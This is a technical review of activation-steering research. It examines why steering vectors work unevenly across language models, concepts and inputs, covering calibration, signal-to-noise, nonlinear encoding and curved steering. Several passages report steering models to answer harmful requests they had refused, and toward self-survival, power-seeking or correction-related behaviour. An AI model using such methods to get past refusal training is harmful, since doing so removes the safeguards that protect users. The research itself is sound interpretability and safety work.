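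Heyman and Vandeputte found larger gains on formatting instructions. Four other models followed 11–19% of the instructions under single-layer steering with a constant strength, and 55–66% under steering with a strength set for each activation. But Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the overall multiplier at 1 in this test, so some of the gain might disappear if the constant strength were tuned.

### What remains after calibration

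An informal test suggests that models also need different relative doses. In the blog post *Same recipe, different curves*, bamdad steered three models towards formality and other qualities of style. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of steering kept rising with the dose until the text lost coherence, and the best usable dose was 0.197, the last before that point. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect peaked and then reversed, and the best doses were 0.055 for formality and 0.087 for sentiment, so Llama needed roughly two to four times as much.

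This is one person's experiment, with one vector per model and concept, crude measures of style, and a Llama vector that was somewhat less stable than Qwen's. In the same post, formality steering seemed to have no effect on Mistral 7B, but the vector sometimes pointed in nearly the opposite direction when it was rebuilt from different subsets of the examples. The flat curve was therefore due to the vector, and Mistral may still be steerable towards formality.

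In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models to refuse more or less and estimated the strength at the midpoint of each response curve. Across six curves from five models, the raw strengths differed by a factor of 479. Dividing them by activation length reduced this factor to 21.7, and also excluding Gemma 3 12B reduced it to 2.68. Scaling strength by activation length therefore removes most of the apparent difference between models, and a modest search over strengths would cover the remaining gap for four of the five. Gemma 3 12B remains an outlier, which Pinto could not trace to a measurement error.

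Differences in the steering strength and layer that models need are differences in potency, the dose needed for a given effect. Pharmacologists distinguish potency from efficacy, the largest effect a drug can produce at any dose, and Pinto applies this distinction to steering. Calibrating the settings for each model can correct for differences in potency. If models still differ when each uses its own best settings, something other than potency has to explain the difference.

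Models seem to respond differently to steering even after tuning. When Raj tuned the layer and strength for each model and behaviour, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.168 in Llama 2, 0.163 in Mistral, 0.088 in Llama 3.1 and 0.081 in Qwen 2.5. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The twofold gap may be partly artificial, because Raj limited how much steering could damage other abilities and tested only strengths from −2 to 2, and because steering can't raise the probability much when a model already gives the intended answer.

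The results of Wu, Zhao and Chen support the same conclusion. With settings chosen for each model, the average effect, measured as a difference in log-probability, was 7.0 in Ministral 8B, 11.0 in Llama 3.1 8B, 13.2 in Qwen3 8B and 21.0 in Gemma 2 9B. A model that makes more extreme predictions can score higher on this measure without being easier to steer in any useful sense.

Wu, Zhao and Chen also compared the five Qwen3 models at one common dose and depth, where the share of concepts that passed varied widely, as described above. But that depth was too shallow for all five, and the same relative dose may not be equivalent across models. In the vision-language model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations had lengths of about 244 to 391, but the differences between emotional and neutral inputs had lengths of only 33 to 59. A relative dose of 1 would have been about seven times as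 long as these differences. In a model where the differences are larger, the same relative dose could be much less extreme.

### When no strength works

Converting strength to relative dose cannot create a working range where there was none, because it multiplies the strength at which the concept appears and the strength at which the text breaks down by the same number. A different layer, a different vector or a strength that varies between tokens might create one.

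How often the best choice is not to steer at all depends on how much lost accuracy is acceptable. Raj looked for settings in 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. With a limit of one percentage point of lost accuracy on any of three standard tests, not steering was best in 32 combinations. With a limit of three points, it was best in only one. The figure of 32 is probably too high, because Raj rejected any setting whose loss might exceed the limit, and sampling error alone is about one point.

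Poor calibration also does not easily explain inputs that move the wrong way. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which uses a modified steering vector, many inputs were anti-steerable even at each model's best layer. For sentiment, the share of anti-steerable inputs was 0% in a Qwen model, 50% in a Llama model and 47% in a Mistral model. For refusal, it was 71%, 31% and 25%, respectively. Steering more strongly in the same direction would not generally help these inputs, and a negative strength would help only if one knew which inputs needed it.

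*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a failed search. It tested 22 layers and five strengths in each of three models. On free text about the model's own survival, a vector averaged over the tokens of example answers raised the behaviour score from 0.12 to 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.23 to 0.76 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the best setting in Qwen3.5 9B raised it only from 0.39 to 0.45. The search used the same five raw strengths at every layer, so a finer one might have done slightly better. Qwen could still be steered towards the behaviour with a better vector. When Hundia and colleagues built the vector from the last token before the answer, with instructions to show the behaviour or its opposite, Qwen's score rose from 0.41 to 0.99.

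## The view that a weak concept signal causes failure

Hundia and colleagues' failure with Qwen came from the vector, not the model, and many other failures may have a similar cause. A difference-of-means vector contains whatever differs on average between the two sets of examples, so it steers badly if the examples also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. It also steers badly if the concept moves the activations in a different direction on each input, because those differences cancel when averaged. Better examples can remove unrelated differences, but they can't help if the model has no consistent direction for the concept.

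### Variation between concepts and inputs

This view goes back to Tan and colleagues, who measured the slope of the logit difference for individual questions in 40 datasets. In a dataset about accepting harmless changes to one's goals, most slopes clustered around a high median. In the dataset on short-sightedness, they formed two clusters, both far from the median. In some datasets, one cluster had negative slopes, meaning those questions were anti-steerable.

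Part of this pattern came from the answer labels. In some datasets, steering worked better towards one letter than the other, and in many it worked better towards "Yes" than towards "No". This differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, because correcting for that preference changes where the model starts but not how far steering moves it. Labels explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and very little in others, so other factors must also contribute.

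Unsuitable settings do not easily explain why steering works poorly on some datasets. Tan and colleagues repeated their search over layers for the datasets with the worst results, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Changing the range of steering strengths also made little difference to which datasets steering worked well on. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets with poor results may be too small or poorly written, that the model may not encode the behaviour linearly, or that one label may cover several behaviours that the model treats separately.

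### Agreement between the examples

Braun and colleagues looked for warning signs in the activations from which they built the vectors for their 36 datasets. Let Δ_i be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and let μ be the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. The mean alignment is:

c̄ = (1/n) Σ_i (μ · Δ_i) / (‖μ‖ ‖Δ_i‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between one pair's difference and the steering vector. The mean alignment is 1 if all the differences point the same way and close to 0 if they are scattered. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5. Their second coordinates cancel in the average, which is (3, 0) and has length 3, so the mean alignment is 3/5, or 0.6.

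In the six most steerable datasets, the individual activation differences aligned well with the steering vector. In the six least steerable, they were scattered, and some were at right angles to it. Across all 36 datasets, higher alignment was associated with a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

Braun shows in a later thesis that disagreement also shortens the vector. In the most steerable datasets, the typical difference was about twice as long as the vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to mean alignments of about 0.5 and 0.25.

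A strength of 1 adds a shorter vector when a dataset has low agreement, so some of the correlation between alignment and effect size would appear even if every vector worked equally well per unit of length. The correlation with anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because a longer vector does not generally help those inputs.

Braun and colleagues also measured how far the two groups of activations overlap along the line through their averages:

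d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the groups' average positions on the line, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances along it. Steering was stronger and more reliable on datasets with a higher d′. This makes sense because adding a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount. If the groups are compact and far apart, that shift takes most activations from one group to the other. If they overlap, an activation's position on the line is a poor indicator of whether the behaviour is present.

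In the thesis, other linear classifiers completely separated the two groups even in datasets where steering worked badly. But Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups of 500 points, even if the labels are meaningless. The separation therefore doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that the difference of means misses them.

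### Whether better examples help

If the examples were the main problem, writing them differently should help. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which combined a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. No format was clearly the best, and steering moved 29% to 43% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the format. Datasets that steered well with one format usually steered well with the others, even though the vectors differed a lot, with cosine similarities between formats ranging from 0.07 to 0.86.

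Instructions made the individual differences align much more closely. With some instruction formats, ten pairs gave almost the same vector as 500. But steering did not improve, likely because every pair contained the same two instructions, so the differences reflected the instructions' wording as well as the behaviour. Mean alignment therefore seems useful for comparing vectors built in the same way, but raising it does not necessarily produce a better vector.

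Braun concludes that the main cause is how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training examples probably cannot solve the problem. The experiment only partly supports this, because all seven formats used the same underlying questions, so any flaw in the questions would have affected all of them. Every test also used the filled-in format, which may have put vectors from the other formats at a disadvantage.

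### The signal-to-noise ratio

The length of the average difference means more when activations within each group vary little. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore divide its square by the variation within the two groups:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the activations with and without the behaviour. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the coordinates' variances, which equals the average squared distance between an activation and its group's mean.

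If ‖μ‖ is 4 and both traces are 20, the ratio is 16/40, or 0.4. If both traces are 80 instead, it is 16/160, or 0.1. The steering vector is equally long in both cases, but in the second the activations are typically twice as far from their group's mean. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so the ratio is easier to compare across models than the vector's length.

Bhattarai and Alhanai computed the ratio for 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 concern personality and beliefs, five truthfulness and seven safety. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and compute the ratio, and the other half to measure the slope of the logit difference. Each combination of dataset and layer counted as one observation. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the slope:

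| Model | Signal-to-noise ratio | Mean alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 |

These correlations are strong for such simple measures, and they hold in three model families. The correlation for the ratio was still 0.74 after controlling separately for the dataset and the layer. The ratio therefore does more than identify datasets that are easy to steer at every layer. The rank correlation after controlling for the dataset was lower, at 0.56.

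Bhattarai and Alhanai also correlated the slope with ‖μ‖² alone on the 26 personality and belief datasets, which tests whether vector length explains the result. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, so length may account for much of the result there. In Qwen 3 4B, length alone correlated more strongly with the slope than the full ratio did. But in Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was −0.03 for length and 0.70 for the ratio, and in Llama 3.2 3B it was 0.12 and 0.65, so the variation within the groups clearly matters in the Llama models.

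None of this shows that a clearer signal causes better steering, since both could result from something else, such as how consistently the model encodes the behaviour. The study also covered only multiple-choice answers and difference-of-means vectors, so the ratio may be less useful for free text or for vectors trained by optimisation.

### What the ratio detects

To find out why the ratio predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known concept direction, v₀:

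x = a·v₀ + Σ_i b_i·v_i

The other directions, v_i, represent unrelated features, and 20 to 120 of these were active in each example. The coefficient a was slightly higher on average in examples with the concept than in those without it. Bhattarai and Alhanai built a difference-of-means vector from 400 pairs and compared it with v₀.

Across 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the vector and v₀. Its correlation with the number of active features was only −0.33, and its correlation with how much the features overlapped was almost zero. Bhattarai and Alhanai take this as evidence that the ratio predicts steering because it indicates whether the vector points in the right direction.

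However, much of the 0.91 follows from how averages behave. With n independent pairs, random variation adds about (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)/n to the squared length of the vector, and almost all of that addition is at right angles to v₀. This gives a rough formula for the cosine between the vector and v₀:

cos² ≈ 1 − 1/(n · SNR)

With 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.4 gives a cosine of 0.997 and a ratio of 0.1 gives 0.987, so random variation would hardly harm either vector in the earlier example. The cosine would fall to 0.71 only if the ratio were as low as 0.005.

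The real vectors that Braun and colleagues built also settled within a few hundred examples, yet many of them steered badly. A lack of examples is therefore a poor explanation for these failures. More likely, the vector settled on the wrong direction because something else, such as the answer labels, consistently accompanies the behaviour in the examples. Or the behaviour may have no single direction. The artificial test provides little evidence about either case, because all its examples share one true direction and its unrelated features vary at random.

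### Distinct behaviours that still steer badly

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) appears to contradict the results on separability. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly the text showed each one. The scores had almost no correlation with the gap between the positive and negative examples (r = −0.045).

But Bas and Novak's measure of the gap ignored variation within each group. For the same model, Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of −0.03 when they left that variation out. Bas and Novak also describe the gap both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores between the example texts, so it is unclear what they measured. Their result is a good reason not to judge a vector by the size of the gap alone, but it is not evidence against judging it by the signal-to-noise ratio.

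Bas and Novak also found that using more examples shortened the average difference vector but improved steering. Averaging should have this effect, although they considered it counterintuitive. In a small sample, leftover noise adds length to the vector in directions unrelated to the concept. More examples remove some of that noise, so the vector becomes shorter and more accurate.

Their comparison of different types of behaviour is a bigger problem for the weak-signal view. These are average trait scores out of 100 for steering and for a prompt telling the model whom or what to imitate:

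| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Prompting the model to imitate public figures worked well, so it had the necessary knowledge. Bas and Novak argue that a fixed vector can change the style of an answer but cannot supply the facts needed for a convincing imitation. If so, a vector for Marie Curie might separate the examples perfectly and still fail to steer the model, because the right addition to the activations depends on the question.

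The low scores may partly reflect poor settings. All the vectors were applied at layer 15, and many of the steering strengths were probably too high, since the steered text had an average coherence of 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting. Still, the large difference between personality traits and public figures suggests that a clear signal is not always enough for steering to work.

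### Refusal examples from the model's own training

If unsuitable examples weaken the signal, the best examples might be those the model learned the behaviour from. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Genesis Steering*, using refusal in Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. They compared Tülu with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model but has different post-training. Llama's post-training data are not public, and Bodin and colleagues know of no overlap between those data and the datasets in the test.

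They built one vector from each of seven sets of examples, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers. They gave every vector the same length and tried every whole-number strength up to 12 on harmful requests and up to 8 on harmless ones. A prompt counted as a success if at least one strength made the model coherently answer a harmful request that it had refused, or refuse a harmless one that it had answered. The table gives the success rate, with equal weight for the two directions:

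| Source of examples | In Tülu's training data? | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot, included rows | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, excluded rows | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

On Tülu, the sources from its own training data averaged 0.957 and the others 0.891. But the same sources also did better on Llama, where the advantage was slightly larger (0.911 vs. 0.821). And the CoCoNot rows that Tülu had trained on worked no better than the ones it hadn't. Tülu's training on these sources therefore doesn't seem to explain why they worked better. They may show refusal more clearly than some of the other sources.

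Poorly chosen examples can also make a model look much harder to steer than it is. In another test, Bodin and colleagues pooled the sources and used statistical scores to guess which examples each model had trained on. On Llama, steering had an average success rate of 0.943 with random selections from the pool, but only 0.489 with the examples ranked highest by one of the scores. On Tülu, the success rate was 0.974 with the same score's top examples and 0.966 with random selections. Bodin and colleagues suggest that selection on Llama reduced the separation between refusals and compliant answers.

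### How this could make models differ

A weak signal can also explain differences between models, because the strength of the signal depends on the model as well as on the concept and the examples. The same texts might give a ratio of 0.4 in one model and 0.1 in another. For example, one model might represent refusal in much the same way across many kinds of request, while another might mix it with the topic or tone of the answer. Their vectors would then differ in quality even though the researcher computed them the same way.

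Several results fit this account. Hundia and colleagues' first recipe produced good vectors for Gemma and Llama but a poor one for Qwen. In the refusal experiment by Bodin and colleagues, Tülu's lead over Llama was 0.030 with WildGuardMix and 0.135 with PKU-SafeRLHF, so the apparent difference between the models depended on the examples. Some of the change in Tülu's lead may be a ceiling effect, since both models scored close to the maximum of 1 with WildGuardMix.

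Tan and colleagues found that mostly the same behaviours steered well in their Llama and Qwen models. The models were less similar in which behaviours had the most variable effects between inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.47 for this variation. Many datasets gave fairly uniform effects in one model and uneven effects in the other. Tan and colleagues suggest that models may differ in how much they mix irrelevant factors, such as answer labels, into their representation of a concept.

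There is still no direct evidence that a weak concept signal explains why steering works better on some models than others. Bhattarai and Alhanai's correlations for each model show that the ratio predicts which datasets and layers steer well within that model. Their overall correlation of 0.76 combines differences between datasets, layers and models, so it does not show that the model with the higher ratio for a given concept is easier to steer. The ratio also describes the activations at one layer before steering. Two models with equally clear signals there could still respond differently if the later layers of one make less use of the direction that the vector changes.

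## The view that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly

A model can represent a concept clearly without having a single direction for it, and the results of Braun and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable when this happens. The concept might lie along a curve, depend on several dimensions at once, or take a form that later layers must transform before it affects the output. Two models could therefore represent a concept equally well but respond differently to steering because only one encodes it along a straight line.

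### What the hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis, on which steering relies, has three parts. Each concept corresponds to a direction, concepts combine by addition, and a concept grows stronger as more of its direction is present. In symbols:

h(x) ≈ b + Σ_i c_i(x) · v_i

Here b is a constant, v_i is the direction for concept i, and c_i(x) is how strongly the text x expresses it. If the equation held exactly, adding αv_k would raise the strength of concept k by α and leave every other concept unchanged.

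*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes the claims about addition and scaling from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. In Olah's examples, the activation for informal feedback is a "feedback" vector plus an "informal" vector, and an ambiguous reference to Monday adds a shorter "Monday" vector than a clear one does. Scaling here refers to the length of the concept's own component. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the length of the whole activation carries little information about concepts.

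A small invented example shows how the hypothesis can fail. Suppose activations have two coordinates. Examples with the concept lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and examples without it lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and adding it to an activation has no effect. Yet the concept is easy to detect, because the product of the two coordinates is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

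### Concepts on a curve

Days of the week are the standard real example. Their activations form a ring in calendar order, with Monday next to Tuesday and Sunday, so adding one fixed vector can't move every day to the next. The shift from Monday to Tuesday is nearly opposite to the shift from Thursday to Friday, and the seven shifts add up to zero.

A vector connects any one day to another, but the straight path between them leaves the ring. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested what happens along that path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line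 or along the curve.

The most probable answer moved through the days in order along the curve. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces naturally. Outputs along the straight line strayed 2.8 times as far as those along the curve, on average across weekdays, months, letters and ages.

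However, both paths end at the same activation. The experiment shows that a curve can spoil partial steering, but not why a vector would fail to reach its target at full strength. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar problem with partial steering in a model that predicts numbers from a bell curve. A difference-of-means vector moved the predictions from around 300 towards 700, but by the time they reached 500 they had become far too spread out.

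Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that the points between the days represent anything in the model. They steered around the same ring in Llama 3.1 8B, but at layer 2, so nearly all of the model's layers still had to process the change. The output barely changed while the activation was near a day, but changed quickly between days. This contrast grew sharper with each layer, and steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response because few layers remained to sharpen it. A vector added at an early layer can therefore seem to do almost nothing at one strength and change the answer completely at a slightly higher one.

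Parts of this famous counterexample are quite linear. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually stayed close to one day's direction and moved 21–27% closer to the centre of the ring, much as Olah's Monday example predicts. Time of day had its own direction, almost at right angles to the ring. Steering along that direction shifted the predicted time of an event by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other, whereas moving halfway to the next day along the ring shifted it by about a minute.

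### Reading the answer at each layer

Curves are one way for steering to fail, and Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tests another, in which the model has the information but has not yet put it into a form that the output can use. The method has four steps:

1. Take prompts whose right answer is a single token, such as "Paris is the capital of", where the answer is "France".
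2. At each layer, apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the activation, as if that layer were the last. The share of prompts for which the right answer gets the highest score is the layer's linear accessibility, A_lin.
3. Train a small nonlinear network f to correct the activation, apply the same output matrix to h + f(h), and call the resulting accuracy A_mlp.
4. Build a difference-of-means vector for one target answer, add it to prompts with other answers, and measure how much the target's probability rises.

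This sorts concepts at a given layer into three cases. If both accuracies are low, the concept is absent and no steering method should work. If only A_mlp is high, the concept is present but not output-aligned, so the difference of means should fail, though another method might succeed. If A_lin is high, the concept is output-aligned and ordinary steering should work. These are the best scores at any layer of Gemma 2 2B, next to the model's own accuracy:

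| Type of question | Model's own answers | Output matrix (A_lin) | With small network (A_mlp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item in a sequence | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Arithmetic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Opposites, plurals, past tenses | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Analogies | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Geography | 0.60 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

Geography has by far the largest gap. The small network recovered every answer, but the output matrix alone recovered only 28%.

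Across uncontrolled question types like these, linear accessibility hardly predicted which ones could be steered well, with a rank correlation of 0.18 that could easily be chance. Billa attributes this to differences in format and in the number of possible answers, and so wrote 25 controlled question families, each with two possible answers, balanced groups and matching templates. One family is about whether a country is in Europe or Asia, and another is about whether something is hot or cold. Across about 24 of these families, the correlation between a family's highest A_lin and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in each of five models.

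Some of that correlation is trivial, because about half the families in Gemma had almost no linear accessibility and almost no steering effect, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Among families with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. These figures come from only 9 to 14 families per model. There were also clear exceptions, such as whether a number is odd or even. That family had an A_lin of 0.27 in Gemma, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point because the vector did not point towards the word "odd".

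The reason A_lin works at all is simple. Let C be the final normalisation followed by the output matrix. Near the end of the model, the effect of adding a vector d is roughly:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering towards "Paris" therefore works if C(d) gives "Paris" a high score. This holds less well at earlier layers, because the later layers also process the vector before the output. In Gemma, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 for all the question types in the table, and steering in the middle of the model did almost nothing. But vectors for behaviour such as sycophancy often work best near the middle. Refusal has no single right token, and when Billa steered it in a small Llama model, the effect followed separability instead and was already large around the middle layer.

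The same answers were more accessible in some models than in others. The highest A_lin for geography was 0.28 in Gemma, 0.54 in Mistral, 0.59 in Qwen 7B and 0.68 in Llama. Some of this difference presumably reflects how well each model answers the questions. For the controlled families, Gemma's scores predicted steering effects in Llama almost as well as Llama's own scores did, so the concept seems to matter more than the model here.

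### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that steering without decoding was more common than decoding without steering. In the more common case, steering could produce an answer that the output matrix could not decode. Nadaf had expected to find the other case. The experiment covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and first letters, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. To build each function vector, Nadaf subtracted the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them.

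Nadaf counted an answer as readable if, at the best layer, the right token was among the ten highest-scoring ones for more than 10% of prompts. Steering counted as working if its accuracy was above 10%. These are the numbers of model-task pairs:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

The most striking case was capitals in the base Llama model, where adding a vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, although applying the output matrix gave the capital for at most 5.6% of unsteered prompts at any layer. Nadaf also applied the output matrix to the function vectors themselves, and even those with over 90% accuracy mostly produced meaningless word fragments.

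The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their vectors have different effects. Billa's vectors push towards one particular answer, so they have to match something the output matrix can decode. A function vector acts more like an instruction to name the capital, and later layers then compute which capital. This would explain why function vectors worked best at early layers in many of these cases, 20 or more layers before any answer could be decoded.

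Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap for capitals. The 5.6% came from the last layer, where the output matrix gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the unsteered model seldom had the capital among its ten most likely next tokens. Steered answers counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens. Some of the improvement may come from getting the model to answer promptly in the expected form.

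Nadaf also found a difference between model families that success rates don't show. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, applying the output matrix to an intermediate layer revealed an object's colour for 92% of prompts after steering, up from 1% before. In Llama and Gemma, steering changed the final answers but left almost no readable trace on the tasks where the answer had been unreadable before. Nadaf suggests that steering vectors write the answer into the activations in Mistral, but change how later layers process the activations in Llama and Gemma. This is plausible, but the experiment did not trace which parts of the models were responsible.

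The prediction that readable answers steer better fits one large difference between models. When the task was to name a word's category, such as "bird" for "robin", steering averaged 90% accuracy in base Gemma and 9% in base Llama. The answer was readable in Gemma but barely readable in Llama. (Nadaf still counts this task as steerable in Llama, apparently because of the best prompt template.) The prediction doesn't fit capitals in the same Llama model, which were almost as unreadable but steered well.

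### Whether "not output-aligned" means "nonlinear"

A concept can be encoded linearly along a direction that the output matrix maps to zero. Suppose the output matrix uses only the first coordinate of an activation. At layer 10 the concept lies along the second coordinate, and layer 20 copies the second coordinate into the first. Linear accessibility would be zero until layer 20, but adding a vector along the second coordinate at layer 10 would easily steer the model.

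Geography in Gemma seems to be partly like this. Billa trained a linear correction for each layer on ordinary text, with no examples of the concepts. At layer 22, the correction raised the output matrix's accuracy on geography from 0.26 to 0.70, so a large part of the gap at that layer was linear. Layer 22 was also the best layer for steering geography. The highest A_lin, however, was at layer 25, the final one, where steering achieved only 0.1% of the best effect. Billa treats the final layer as an anomaly, and with it excluded, the diagnostic identified a layer where steering worked.

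The small network's perfect score is also less informative than it looks. Gemma answered only 60% of the geography questions correctly, so the network must have done more than read the answers Gemma was about to give. It may have learned some answers from its own training prompts or worked them out. For example, it found the next item in a sequence for 91% of prompts at layer 5, but a small network could learn that Thursday follows Wednesday even if the model had not computed it.

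Nadaf guarded against this by using separate inputs for training and testing and by training a second network on shuffled answers. For the colours of objects, the main network put the right answer in its top ten for 82–88% of prompts, but the network trained on shuffled answers did at least as well, because there are only a few common colours to guess. After this check, the nonlinear network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where steering had worked without a readable answer, and no reader recovered it in the other five.

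Nadaf describes the five recovered cases as nonlinearly encoded, but the experiment does not establish that. The only linear correction tested could rescale and shift each coordinate separately. It could not copy one coordinate into another, so it would have missed the concept in the example above. Distinguishing nonlinear encoding from linear encoding that this correction missed would require a full linear reader, trained and tested on the same prompts as the nonlinear one.

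Billa trained a linear classifier that was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. This accuracy may not show that the concepts were linear throughout and that steering needs something more, because the target answer was rare (56 of 564 geography prompts and 10 of 433 sequence prompts). Unless Billa balanced the groups, a classifier that always guessed "not the target" would have been right 90% of the time on geography and 98% on sequences.

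### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's note of November 2026 challenges the claims about scaling and addition more directly. In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards only one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on which of four strengths it is multiplied by. In the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task.

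This is possible because the layers after the steering layer are nonlinear. Many neural networks contain units that output max(0, z), which is zero until the input z passes a threshold. Three such units can detect one particular strength:

f(α) = max(0, α − 1) − 2 · max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

This function is 0 at strength 1, 1 at strength 2, and 0 again from strength 3 upwards. Other units with other thresholds could detect other strengths of the same vector. The effects of two vectors can also fail to add. If x and y are the amounts of the two vectors, max(0, x + y − 1) is zero when only one is present at strength 1, but positive when both are. Language models use smoother units, and far more of them, which gives a training procedure many ways to find vectors like Hewitt's.

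One objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors whose meaning changes with steering strength, and a difference-of-means vector might never behave that way. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes a vector natural, that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better anyway. This is a fair reply to the claim that every direction has one fixed meaning, but it doesn't show how often ordinary vectors change meaning with strength. Many of them have a range in which more strength gives more of the same concept, as sentiment did in the steered summaries, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

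Some evidence suggests that ordinary steering vectors also differ from what the hypothesis predicts. Shukla reasoned in *Behavior Is Not Representation* that a vector for a concept should contain the sparse autoencoder feature for the same concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The mismatch could be due to the features as much as the vectors, since sparse autoencoder features are themselves rather poor at steering.

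Hewitt's result is a reason for caution when comparing models, because a vector's effect at one strength may not predict its effect at another. It does not explain why models differ, though, since such vectors presumably exist in any model with nonlinear layers, including models that are easy to steer. To explain a difference, one would have to show that ordinary vectors lose their meaning at lower strengths, or more often, in the model that is harder to steer.

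### Curved steering as a test

If nonlinear encoding causes steering to fail, a method that follows the curve should work where a fixed vector does not, and it should help most in the models that seem hardest to steer. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on models from two families. The method converts each activation into new coordinates that include products of the original ones, similar to the product that detected the concept in the four-point example. It then adds a difference of means in those coordinates and converts the result back, so the change to the original activation depends on where that activation started.

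The first four rows of the table give the increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in a judge's score out of 100 for free text.

| Target | Phi 3.5 mini, linear | Phi 3.5 mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
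| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

The first four rows match what the nonlinear view predicts. Phi hardly responded to linear steering, and the curved method moved it much further, especially towards accepting correction. Tests of linear vectors alone would have suggested that these behaviours were nearly unsteerable in Phi.

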